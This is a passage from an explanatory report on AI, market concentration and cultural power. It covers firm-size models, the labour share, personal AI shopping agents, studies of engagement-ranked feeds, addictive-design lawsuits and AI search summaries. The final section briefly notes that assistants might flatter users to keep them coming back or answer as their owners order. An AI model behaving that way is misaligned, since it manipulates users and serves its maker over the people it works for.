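Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, ask whether AI could remove these limits. All three work at Google DeepMind, which has a commercial interest in the subject, and they describe their results as scenarios, not forecasts. They separate competence, which is how well workers do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their main example, the output per worker of a firm with m workers is:

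output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y* − 1)

L is the firm's competence. The second term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off, and φ (set at 7/4) fixes the size of this gain. The third term combines the help workers get from colleagues with the attention those colleagues take up. It depends on y*, the workers' average level of coordination. When y* is below 1, this term shrinks as the firm grows. Output per worker is highest at the size where one more worker would cost as much in coordination as the firm would gain from dividing the work further:

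m* = φ/(1 − y*) − 1

The best size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6 workers for y* = 0.75, the level Imas and colleagues assign to their human coders. It rises to 1.75/0.125 − 1 = 13 workers for y* = 0.875 and 174 for y* = 0.99.

This also explains why firms would stay separate. At a coordination level of 0.75, twelve coders produce 59.5 units in two firms of six, but 57.2 in a single firm. At 0.875, the same formula gives 75.9 units for the two firms and 78.8 for the single firm, so merging would increase output.

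When y* reaches 1, the third term equals 1 at every size, so coordination no longer reduces output per worker as a firm grows. The formula for m* would divide by zero, and there is no best size. At exactly 1, large firms still have only a slight advantage, because a firm of 100 already achieves 98% of the highest possible output per worker. Above 1, the third term grows with the firm. At y* = 1.1, for example, a large firm that becomes ten times larger produces about 26% more per worker. In a big enough market, the largest firm could then undercut all the others.

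AI might pass this threshold even though people can't, because copies of one model share the same knowledge, can hand over all their work in progress and can pursue a single goal. Better performance on individual tasks wouldn't be enough, because doubling it would double output per worker at every firm size and leave the best size unchanged. A higher score on a test of a single model is therefore of little use in predicting whether giant firms will emerge.

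Current systems are well short of the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates of between 0.48 and 0.68 for teams of AI agents. With these estimates, the formula would give a best team size of two to five agents, although the value of φ was chosen only for illustration. The estimates also leave out the value of finishing sooner, which is a main reason for using a team. So far, AI seems to be associated with smaller firms. Start-ups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than comparable young companies, according to research that Imas and colleagues cite. A possible reason, based on their model, is that AI has improved faster at tasks than at coordination.

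A giant firm in this model also has no market power. Anyone can rent copies of the AI at the same price, so a rival could replace the giant if it charged more than its costs. Real companies may be harder to replace. A developer could keep its best AI for its own use, or rent it to competitors only on poor terms. This foreclosure would stop competitors from copying its methods, and its size would then give it power over prices.

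Imas and colleagues write that several things would probably stop one firm from taking over, including regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts. A huge firm also can't sell enough in a small market to use its advantage, so in their example firms with human workers survive there even after AI coordination passes 1.

### Who earns the income when AI does the work?

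Workers receive part of national income, called the labour share, and the rest goes to owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. In developed countries, owners have historically received between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the owners' share could rise to nearly 100% once AI and robots can replace human labour throughout the economy.

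Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns on their wealth. They think he was wrong about the past, because as owners accumulate capital, the return on it falls and wages rise. For example, a workshop with two workers has little use for a third hammer.

Suppose a country has $100 billion of capital that earns 5% a year, or $5 billion, and the owners double it. If there are too few workers to use the new machines, the return might fall to 2%. The owners would then earn only $4 billion, while better-equipped workers would earn more. But if robots can run the machines, the return might fall only to 4.5%, and the owners would earn $9 billion. Trammell and Patel expect the second outcome to become normal with advanced AI. But they accept that labour's share of income could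 even increase if some essential work still needed people.

Who owns the capital would then matter a great deal. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the US coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares. Poorer Americans who have wealth often hold much of it in their homes, which contribute nothing to making or running AI.

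Even fewer people can invest in private companies, which held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19%. Trammell and Patel expect this share to keep growing, partly because firms go public to reach more investors. If a few people owned nearly all the wealth, a firm would gain little by selling shares to everyone else. It could stay private, leaving the public no way to invest in it.

Concentrated wealth is different from corporate power, though. Millions of people own shares in a large listed company through their pensions, while its executives and a few big shareholders control it. A lower labour share mainly changes who receives income, but it also makes companies less dependent on their staff, which weakens one check on the people who run them.

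Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, finds it plausible that capital owners' share of income will grow, perhaps to 60% or 70%, but argues that it will reach 100% only under very special conditions. Either human labour would have to become worthless, which requires that people have no comparative advantage in any task, or capital would have to keep growing faster than labour without limit.

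For capital to grow without limit, new investment must always earn enough to cover equipment's loss of value and the return that savers demand for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year. Rapid progress makes this harder by making equipment obsolete sooner. If savers want 4%, a $100,000 robot that loses 10% of its value each year must earn $14,000 a year. If better robots arrive so quickly that it loses 30%, it must earn $34,000. If investments stop earning enough, people stop adding to the capital stock, and workers keep part of the national income. According to Albrecht, the writer Séb Krier also concludes that Trammell and Patel's result depends on a "knife-edge".

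This is a good objection to the claim that labour's share will fall to zero, but much weaker evidence that the problem is small. If owners received 70% of national income and share ownership stayed as unequal as it is now, the change would still be enormous. Historical evidence can't settle the matter. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour in the US economy, but the studies it covered date from 1961 to 2017.

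Workers can receive a smaller share of the economy and still be better off if the economy grows enough. The economist William Nordhaus illustrated this by imagining capital taking nearly all of an ever-growing cake while workers get larger and larger crumbs. Athey and Scott Morton reply that workers benefit only if the goods that capital produces become cheap. That depends on whether AI companies have to compete on price.

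### Agents that choose what people buy

Consumers could come to depend on AI companies as well. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warns in *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) that AI agents could concentrate market power in a few gatekeepers, companies that others must go through to reach their customers.

Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, sets out the report's argument. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for ordinary consumers. He writes that these companies want people to use a single assistant to buy groceries, book holidays and deal with government services, where they now use dozens of apps and websites. (The same assistant could also choose their news, which raises separate questions about influence over opinion.)

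One danger is that an AI company whose agent shops for people could charge sellers high commissions. Suppose a shop sells shoes for $100 a pair and its costs are $80 a pair. A 15% commission would take $15 of its $20 profit. To keep making $20, the shop would have to charge about $118. It could refuse to pay the commission, but if most of its customers shopped through the agent, it would lose them.

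A company could also have its agent favour sellers that pay the company. Search engines and online shops already sell prominent positions, but people can scroll past the advertisements. Someone who asks an agent to buy a kettle may never learn what else was available.

Colville also warns of surveillance pricing, in which a company uses what it knows about a person to decide what to charge them. An agent with access to someone's email might find that they must be at a wedding on Saturday. If an airline got that information, it could raise the fare.

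Established technology companies have an advantage because they own many of the products an agent needs to work with. Colville lists 29 Google products and 18 Microsoft products around the companies' assistants, and notes that many of these products steer users towards the company's own services. An assistant that can already read someone's calendar and email is useful from the first day, while a newcomer has to ask for access. The longer people use one agent, the more they have to explain again if they switch.

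However, owning the device isn't enough. Apple controls the software on every iPhone, yet Colville describes its long struggle to make its assistant, Siri, work properly. OpenAI and Anthropic have entered the market without a widely used phone or operating system of their own. Agents could also weaken existing gatekeepers. If an agent can check a thousand shops in a few seconds, its user has less reason to start with Amazon, and a small manufacturer has less need to pay Amazon for a good position in its listings.

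Colville agrees that the risks are lower if people can easily change agents, because a company that treats its users badly will lose them. It is too early to know how often people will switch, since these products have been on sale for only a few months. His argument is about companies' incentives, and there is little evidence yet of how they actually behave.

Athey and Scott Morton's reasoning about fees may also apply here. A commission on each sale is like a usage fee, and a charge for being listed is like an access fee. If a government capped only commissions, the owner of a dominant agent could raise listing charges to compensate.

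### What happened in industries that adopted AI

If AI lets large companies pull ahead, industries that adopt more of it should become more concentrated. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026), a draft paper published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, finds that they did for a while, but that this pattern then stopped.

The researchers had no direct record of which firms used AI, so they measured how many of each firm's job advertisements asked for AI skills. They then compared, industry by industry, the growth of AI hiring with changes in concentration and markups (how far prices exceed the cost of production) among listed US companies. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in AI hiring, which is roughly a typical difference between industries.

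| Measure | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest firm's share of industry sales | 8.1 percentage points higher | 0.1 points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Herfindahl–Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) | 30% higher | 0.6% higher (not statistically significant) |
| Average markup | 5% higher | 4% higher |

The drop in the first row is too large to dismiss as statistical noise. Even at the top of the usual margin of error, the later figure would be under 3 points. But these are correlations, and successful firms may have hired more AI specialists because they had more money. The measure may also have become less reliable, because a small firm that subscribes to a chatbot doesn't need to advertise for an AI engineer. Job advertisements could therefore miss many firms that adopted AI after 2022.

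The result for markups is harder to interpret because Firooz and colleagues compare a firm's sales with only the direct cost of the goods it sold. If a company replaces production staff with software and records the software as a different kind of expense, its measured markup rises even if its prices and total costs stay the same. If the figures reflect real markups, firms have kept part of their savings from AI instead of passing it on to customers.

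Firooz and colleagues explain the change in concentration with a model in which a firm must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. At first, only large firms find this worthwhile. As AI improves, they produce more cheaply and take sales from other firms. Later, AI becomes cheap enough for smaller firms, which win some of those sales back. Concentration therefore rises until about 15% of firms have adopted AI, then falls. The same pattern appears when firms can use their own data to improve their AI, even though large firms have more data.

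About 18% of US businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in the paper. Firooz and colleagues therefore expect concentration to fall as adoption spreads. This prediction is uncertain because adoption in their calibrated model is 15.2%, almost exactly at the turning point where further adoption starts to lower concentration. A small error could put the real economy on the other side of that point. Estimates of adoption also vary widely. In a survey of executives that they cite, about 70% of firms reported actively using AI.

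In the model, markups behave differently from concentration. If adoption spreads because AI becomes cheaper, the average markup keeps rising, since firms' costs fall faster than their prices. If it spreads because AI becomes easier to introduce, the average markup eventually falls. Firooz and colleagues take the steady link between AI hiring and markups since 2010 as a sign that adoption has spread mainly because AI became cheaper.

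None of this evidence tests whether a dominant AI supplier could exploit its customers. Firooz and colleagues study companies that use AI, and their model assumes that new AI producers can freely enter the market. A thousand small insurers could compete fiercely while all paying high fees to the same developer. The insurance industry would then look healthy by every measure in the table except perhaps the markup.

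*Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD working paper, does separate firms that use AI from firms that develop it. It draws on several detailed datasets and finds no significant increase in market power among firms that adopted non-generative AI. Its evidence on generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is only descriptive. That evidence suggests opportunities for smaller firms, but also advantages for firms that were already more capable.

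There are more signs of growing market power among companies that develop AI than among those that use it. Industries in which a few firms do most of the AI innovation also tend to have more concentrated sales. Markups have grown faster at firms that patent AI inventions, especially in information and communication technology, where AI is itself a product for sale. Large incumbents also frequently buy AI start-ups, some of which might have become their competitors. However, the same pattern would appear if inventive firms just made better products, and *Competition in the age of AI* doesn't rule that out.

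### Does slow adoption give competitors time?

A more hopeful argument is that AI will spread slowly enough for markets to adjust. Gradual change would give rivals time to copy what works, new suppliers time to enter and workers time to move to other jobs. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) points out that large-scale use of AI began only recently, and that firms usually take longer to reorganise than to adopt a new technology. It recommends targeted enforcement of existing laws and investment in skills and infrastructure.

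Labour market evidence gives this view some support. According to the research that Imas and colleagues review, AI has so far had little effect on total employment, but employment of junior workers in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by between 7.7% and 19%, depending on the study. One study found that only 3–7% of the time workers saved with chatbots translated into higher pay, although its data predate firms' use of AI agents.

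AI could also increase competition if it helps small firms do more. Digital Watch's *OECD paper examines competition effects of AI adoption in downstream markets* summarises another OECD study, which finds that AI may make it easier for new firms to enter a market. How much easier depends on their access to data and computing power, and on their own abilities.

However, slow adoption can also help the leaders. In Firooz and colleagues' model, large firms gain market share while few others use AI, so a longer early phase gives them more time to grow. *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI* (Calvino, Costa and Haerle, 2026) finds across several countries that firms using AI tend to be more productive, partly because they already had better-educated staff and more digital technology. A firm without these can get less out of the same AI subscription than a rival that has them.

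AI could displace workers suddenly even after a slow start. In one of Imas and colleagues' simulations, AI agents' skill at their tasks stays constant while their coordination gradually improves. All twelve human specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms staffed only by AI become cheaper than firms staffed by people. All twelve then lose their jobs. This happens well before the threshold of 1 at which a single giant firm could take over, so a market could suddenly lose its human workforce while it still had many competing firms.

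## What did recommendation systems built for engagement do?

Social media feeds have chosen posts and videos for their users for years, just as an AI agent might choose a kettle. They are the nearest precedent for the cultural power that AI could give companies, and researchers have had time to measure their effects. Social media had 5.24 billion active users in late 2025, and a typical user spent more than two hours a day on it, according to *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026).

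Most large platforms order their feeds with systems tuned to maximise engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, replies and time spent.

### How a feed ranks posts

A feed usually works in three steps, which Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*. A quick, rough filter picks candidate posts. A slower model then predicts how the user will react to each one and turns the predictions into a score. Finally, the system adjusts the order, for example to avoid showing several similar posts in a row.

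The score is usually a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it or stay on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Platforms often add more to the sum of predicted engagement, such as predicted answers to user surveys or a penalty for posts that seem to break the rules.

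Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system could show a user either a friend's holiday photo or an angry post about politics. It predicts a 20% chance that the user will like the photo and a 1% chance that they will reply to it. For the political post, it predicts an 8% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply. A like is always worth 1 point.

| Points for a reply | Score of the photo | Score of the political post | Shown first |
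| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.13 | Photo |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.23 | Tie |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.58 | Political post |

The order reverses once a reply counts for more than three likes, even though neither the posts nor the user has changed. The engineer who set the weight may never have seen either post. The system also counts a furious reply the same as a friendly one, unless someone has built it to tell them apart.

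### When people do things they don't want to do

Engagement shows what economists call revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options they notice. Lazar and colleagues contrast these with considered preferences, the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. For example, someone who stays up reading angry posts reveals a preference for them, but with more self-control may have chosen to sleep.

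*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares building a recommendation system for engagement to hosting a party where a guest empties a bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl, even though the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

In their mathematical model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each post or video, the impulsive side wants another with probability p, and if it does, the user carries on without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides. With probability q, it is still interested after an item. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until the impulsive side lets go. This gives:

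expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item that the user still wants, and W is the value of spending the same time on something else. In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted and the second covers the rest. If the expected benefit is negative, the reflective side decides not to use the platform at all.

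Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 90%. The user then wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each.

| Chance that impulse takes over (p) | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 85% | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A company that tries to maximise the length of visits will settle on visits of 15 items, from which the user gets nothing. If it makes them slightly longer, one of its heaviest users suddenly deletes the app.

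The company could also get longer visits by offering better content. If q rises to about 93% and impulse plays no part, the user again looks at 14 items but gains 7 from them, compared with 1 for the user in the third row. Because both visits are the same length, the company can't tell from length alone which kind of content it is serving. Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the company wants its users to be happy, but a company that earns more from advertising when people stay longer has less reason to find out which kind it is.

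More tempting content can sometimes be better for the user. Suppose that v also rises steadily with p, from 1.5 when p is 0% towards 1.9 as p approaches 100%. The user's benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as p goes from zero to 50%, before falling to zero at about 90%. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's benefit up to a point, but the company can't tell from engagement alone where that point is.

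Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users' reflective preferences are their real ones. A critic could object that people may say in a survey that they want documentaries because it sounds better than wanting gossip. Because the model relies on this assumption, it can show how a feed might fail its users but not how often this happens.

### Scale, data and Facebook's change of 2018

This method of ranking also favors large platforms. More users produce more data, which improves the recommendations and attracts more users, and the same loop helped search engines and social networks grow. Lazar and colleagues point out that a platform can collect the data only if people read, watch and reply on the platform itself, so it has a reason to keep them there. As the loop repeats, the platform's owner can direct more of people's attention. A rival with an equally good algorithm but no record of what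 people clicked on would make worse recommendations. Platforms have refused to share these records, citing competition and data-protection law.

Facebook is the best-known example of what changing a recommendation system's weights can do. In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations among friends and family, over passively consumed videos and articles. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook, but that the time would be more valuable. The change was an attempt to move away from the crudest measures of engagement.

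The Wall Street Journal described the new weights in 2021, using internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, a simple reshare 5 and a substantial comment 30. With 30 points for a reply, the political post in the example above would score 1.58 and the holiday photo 0.50. According to the newspaper, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One party in Poland estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%. Facebook responded that a ranking change was not the source of the world's political divisions, and it later removed part of the boost for posts on civic and health topics.

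The Polish party's figure is its own estimate, and nobody can know what it would have posted under the old weights. But the case suggests that a ranking system can affect what people write as well as what they read. Most experiments on feeds can't detect the effect on what people write.

### Twitter: angrier posts that users didn't ask for

Milli and colleagues studied the gap between what people engage with and what they say they want. Over two weeks in February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of 806 US users. They also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets could separate the algorithm's effect from the users' own choice of whom to follow.

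The results are in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much a measure normally varies. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

| Measure | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD (worse) |
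| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 SD |

Users therefore liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the newest tweets overall, but for political tweets they preferred the newest. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so for political posts at least, it increased engagement while showing users less of what they said they wanted.

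Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The re-ranked feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets from the other political side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the opposing side. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make a feed more pleasant but more one-sided, although a larger pool might have included civil tweets from the other side.

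The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They rated each tweet immediately after reading it, so if they felt worse about the other party, that feeling may not have led to a lasting change of opinion.

### Facebook and Instagram: less use, the same opinions

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for longer-lasting effects. During the 2020 US election, they gave some users a chronological feed for three months while others kept the normal algorithm. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram.

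People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political content (about 15% more on Facebook) and more content from untrustworthy sources (about 69% more on Facebook), but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their opinions on issues, their feelings about the other party and their political knowledge did not change significantly.

In an experiment on Facebook, Guess and other researchers removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds. These users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes stayed the same. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a related experiment with 23,377 users. Cutting content from like-minded sources by about a third also had no measurable effect on eight measures of attitudes.

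Meta, which owns both platforms, helped to run these studies. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), the company could reject a research design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the lead academic authors had the final say over what they wrote. The samples were so large that the null results are hard to attribute to a lack of data.

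### X: an effect in one direction only

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found something different on X, formerly Twitter. Without the company's help, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Unlike the Meta studies, theirs included people who had previously used the chronological feed, so they could test the effect of switching the algorithm on.

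The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
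| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the changes in the first column are statistically significant. The second column's group had 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 in the first, so a small sample can't explain the lack of effect there. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with, how they felt about the two parties or how satisfied they were with life.

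Gauthier and colleagues trace the effect to the posts the algorithm showed. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal ones and 58% fewer from news organisations than the chronological feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then keep appearing even in a chronological feed. After the experiment, these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched to the algorithm.

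However, the algorithmic feed was the default, so the people who were using the chronological feed at the start had chosen it. They may have been unusual in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effects also seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

### Why the results differ

The Meta experiments only switched the algorithm off. If a feed changes people mainly when they first use it, by leading them to new accounts, an experiment on people who have used it for years will find little effect. The results on X support this explanation, because switching the algorithm off had no political effect there either. It would also explain why Gauthier and colleagues could accept Guess and colleagues' data and still doubt that algorithms have no political influence. The explanation is only plausible, because nobody has yet run an experiment on Facebook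 that switches the algorithm on for some users and off for others.

The studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues asked about feelings right after each tweet, when an effect is easiest to find. Guess and colleagues measured attitudes over weeks or months. The experiment on X found changes in opinions about current events but none in party loyalty, which people build up over many years. In both the Facebook and X experiments, switching from one existing feed to the other made no detectable difference to feelings towards the opposing party.

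The platforms also differed. X is unusually political, and its algorithm increased the amount of political content, while Facebook's and Instagram's reduced it. Designs that target hostility directly may have stronger effects than a choice between two ordinary feeds. The Decoder describes a 2024 experiment with 1,256 X users in which re-ranking posts that expressed partisan hostility changed how users felt about the other party.

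All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stayed the same. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm promotes them, as Facebook's researchers feared, those posts will also appear in the chronological feeds used for comparison. An experiment can then find no difference between the two feeds even though the algorithm has made both worse. Measuring this effect would require changing the ranking for a whole country, or at least for whole communities of people who read one another. The null results are therefore good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little to that person's politics, but much weaker evidence about what society would be like without engagement ranking.

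### Apps that people would pay to get rid of

Someone with perfect self-control could still be stuck on a platform they dislike because everyone they know is on it. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with more than 1,000 US college students, who made choices involving money and deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Some of the choices could actually take effect, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

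Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if other students kept using the apps, so by the usual economic measure the apps were valuable to them. But when the researchers asked users about deactivating the app for all participating students at their university, including themselves, the average user was willing to pay $24 to be without TikTok and $6 to be without Instagram. People who didn't use the apps were willing to pay even more.

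Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, meaning a product that people feel pressure to use because others do, even though they would prefer it didn't exist. A student who leaves alone misses party invitations and jokes, but if everybody left, the invitations would be sent some other way. Among users who wanted the app gone for everyone but kept using it, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

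The estimated size of the trap depends on the question asked. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the app on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Four weeks without an app on one campus is a much smaller change than a world without it, so the answers need not match. As a check, the researchers asked about a maps app, and only 5% of participants wanted a world without that. College students are among the heaviest users of social media, and older people may feel less pressure to join in.

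The trap makes it harder to rely on competition to protect users. A new app with a feed that was better for users would have to attract a student's friends as well as the student. If it succeeded, it could create the same pressure on anyone who didn't join. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore favour limits on design features that increase the fear of missing out, even in markets with many competitors.

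### The law on addictive design

US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over addiction have focused on how the companies designed their products, including endless scrolling, notifications and like counts.

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. It was the second such verdict in two days, after one in New Mexico, as Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported. The Los Angeles award was $6 million, which Meta takes in about every 16 minutes. The case matters because many similar ones are pending. Associated Press' *States take Meta to trial in California in the biggest fight yet* (2026) reports thousands of lawsuits against Meta over child safety.

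In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, which rested on the claim that Meta and Google had designed their services to be addictive (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

A much larger case opened in federal court in Oakland in August. Four states argued that Meta had known its products could hook children and had lied about the danger (Ruwitch, 2026, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*). About a week later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, roughly 8% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, to settle the claims of 47 states.

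The proposed settlement would also change Meta's products, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Children would have a hard daily time limit and get no push notifications during school hours on weekdays. Meta would limit features that encourage comparison, such as like counts, and do more to check users' ages. But none of the terms Ortutay lists would stop Meta from ranking adults' feeds by engagement. The settlement cut the trial short, so the jury never decided whether the states' accusations were true.

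The European Union has regulated the ranking system more directly. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, and to offer a feed that isn't based on a profile of the user. Regulators can act under this law without waiting for an injured person to sue. In 2024, TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a programme that rewarded people for watching videos, after the European Commission opened a case about the programme's addictive effects. In February 2026, the Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's main design also broke the law, citing its endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender system. TikTok can answer this formal accusation before any final finding, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

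A verdict about one young woman is weak evidence about the average user, and an average can hide serious harm to a few people. The court cases are better evidence about power. States could force Meta, one of the world's richest companies, to pay and to redesign parts of its products, so its power had limits. But Meta agreed to those changes only in 2026, about three years after the states sued, which is a large part of a teenager's adolescence.

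### How much power did the feeds give companies?

The companies gained a great deal of power over people's attention. On every platform in these experiments, changing the feed changed what people saw, and it often changed how long they stayed. Many of the students kept using apps they would have paid to remove from their campus. This is close to Weber's idea of power as getting one's way despite resistance, although most of these students resisted only by wishing the app were gone.

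The evidence for power over beliefs is weaker. About 25% of X users who switched to the algorithmic feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. A difference of this size could decide a close vote, as in Lazar's example of the evenly divided electorate. But three quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed when the study began, so the study couldn't measure how first exposure affected them. None of these experiments tested whether a company could keep shifting opinion by repeatedly changing the algorithm's weights.

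The experiments also don't show whether anyone at X wanted to shift opinions. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. A system built only to increase engagement could favour one side because that side's posts draw more replies. In that case the company would influence opinion without having chosen the political outcome. This would become political power if the people who set the weights noticed the effect and kept it because they liked it. Users would see the same feed either way, so outsiders would need the company's internal records to tell which had happened.

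## How could AI assistants give their makers influence over culture?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini writes its own answers, so its maker can affect the wording of what people read as well as the selection, whereas a social media feed chooses among posts that other people wrote. That influence could come from the sources an assistant draws on, arguments that change people's minds, suggestions that make people's writing more alike, flattery that keeps them coming back, or an owner's order to answer in a certain way. Large experiments have measured the effects on clicks and opinions, but most of the evidence on owners' orders comes from a few occasions when one went visibly wrong.

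### Choosing sources and facts

Few people rely on chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call it their main source. According to the University of Oxford, these figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Press Gazette notes that use didn't rise in the UK or the US. Use is more common among the youngest adults (17%) than the oldest (5%). About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a news source is reliable, and the answer could affect their trust in that source for years.

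AI answers inside search engines matter more for now. Google often puts an AI Overview, a summary written by its Gemini model, above the usual links. Fortune (2025) reported Pew Research Center data showing that 8% of users who saw a summary clicked on a traditional link, half the rate of users who didn't see one. But perhaps Google shows summaries mostly for simple questions, where people wouldn't have clicked on a link anyway.

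*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment on how Google's AI summaries affect visits to other websites. For two weeks, 1,065 US users ran a browser extension, which for some of them removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Most participants didn't work out what the study was about. On the roughly 42% of searches that triggered a summary, people clicked on ordinary results 0.61 times per search without the summary and 0.38 times with it. Across all searches, the summaries led to roughly 10 fewer visits to other websites per 100 searches. Publishers lost visitors, but clicks on Google's advertisements didn't change. Users who never saw the summaries were just as satisfied with their searches.

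Publishers' own figures fit this. Google referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, according to data from the analytics firm Chartbeat reported in *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Visits to top US news sites fell by 30% between November 2024 and August 2026, according to *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). That comparison exaggerates the decline because it starts in the month of a presidential election. Some readers have also moved to video, so AI answers probably explain only part of each decline.

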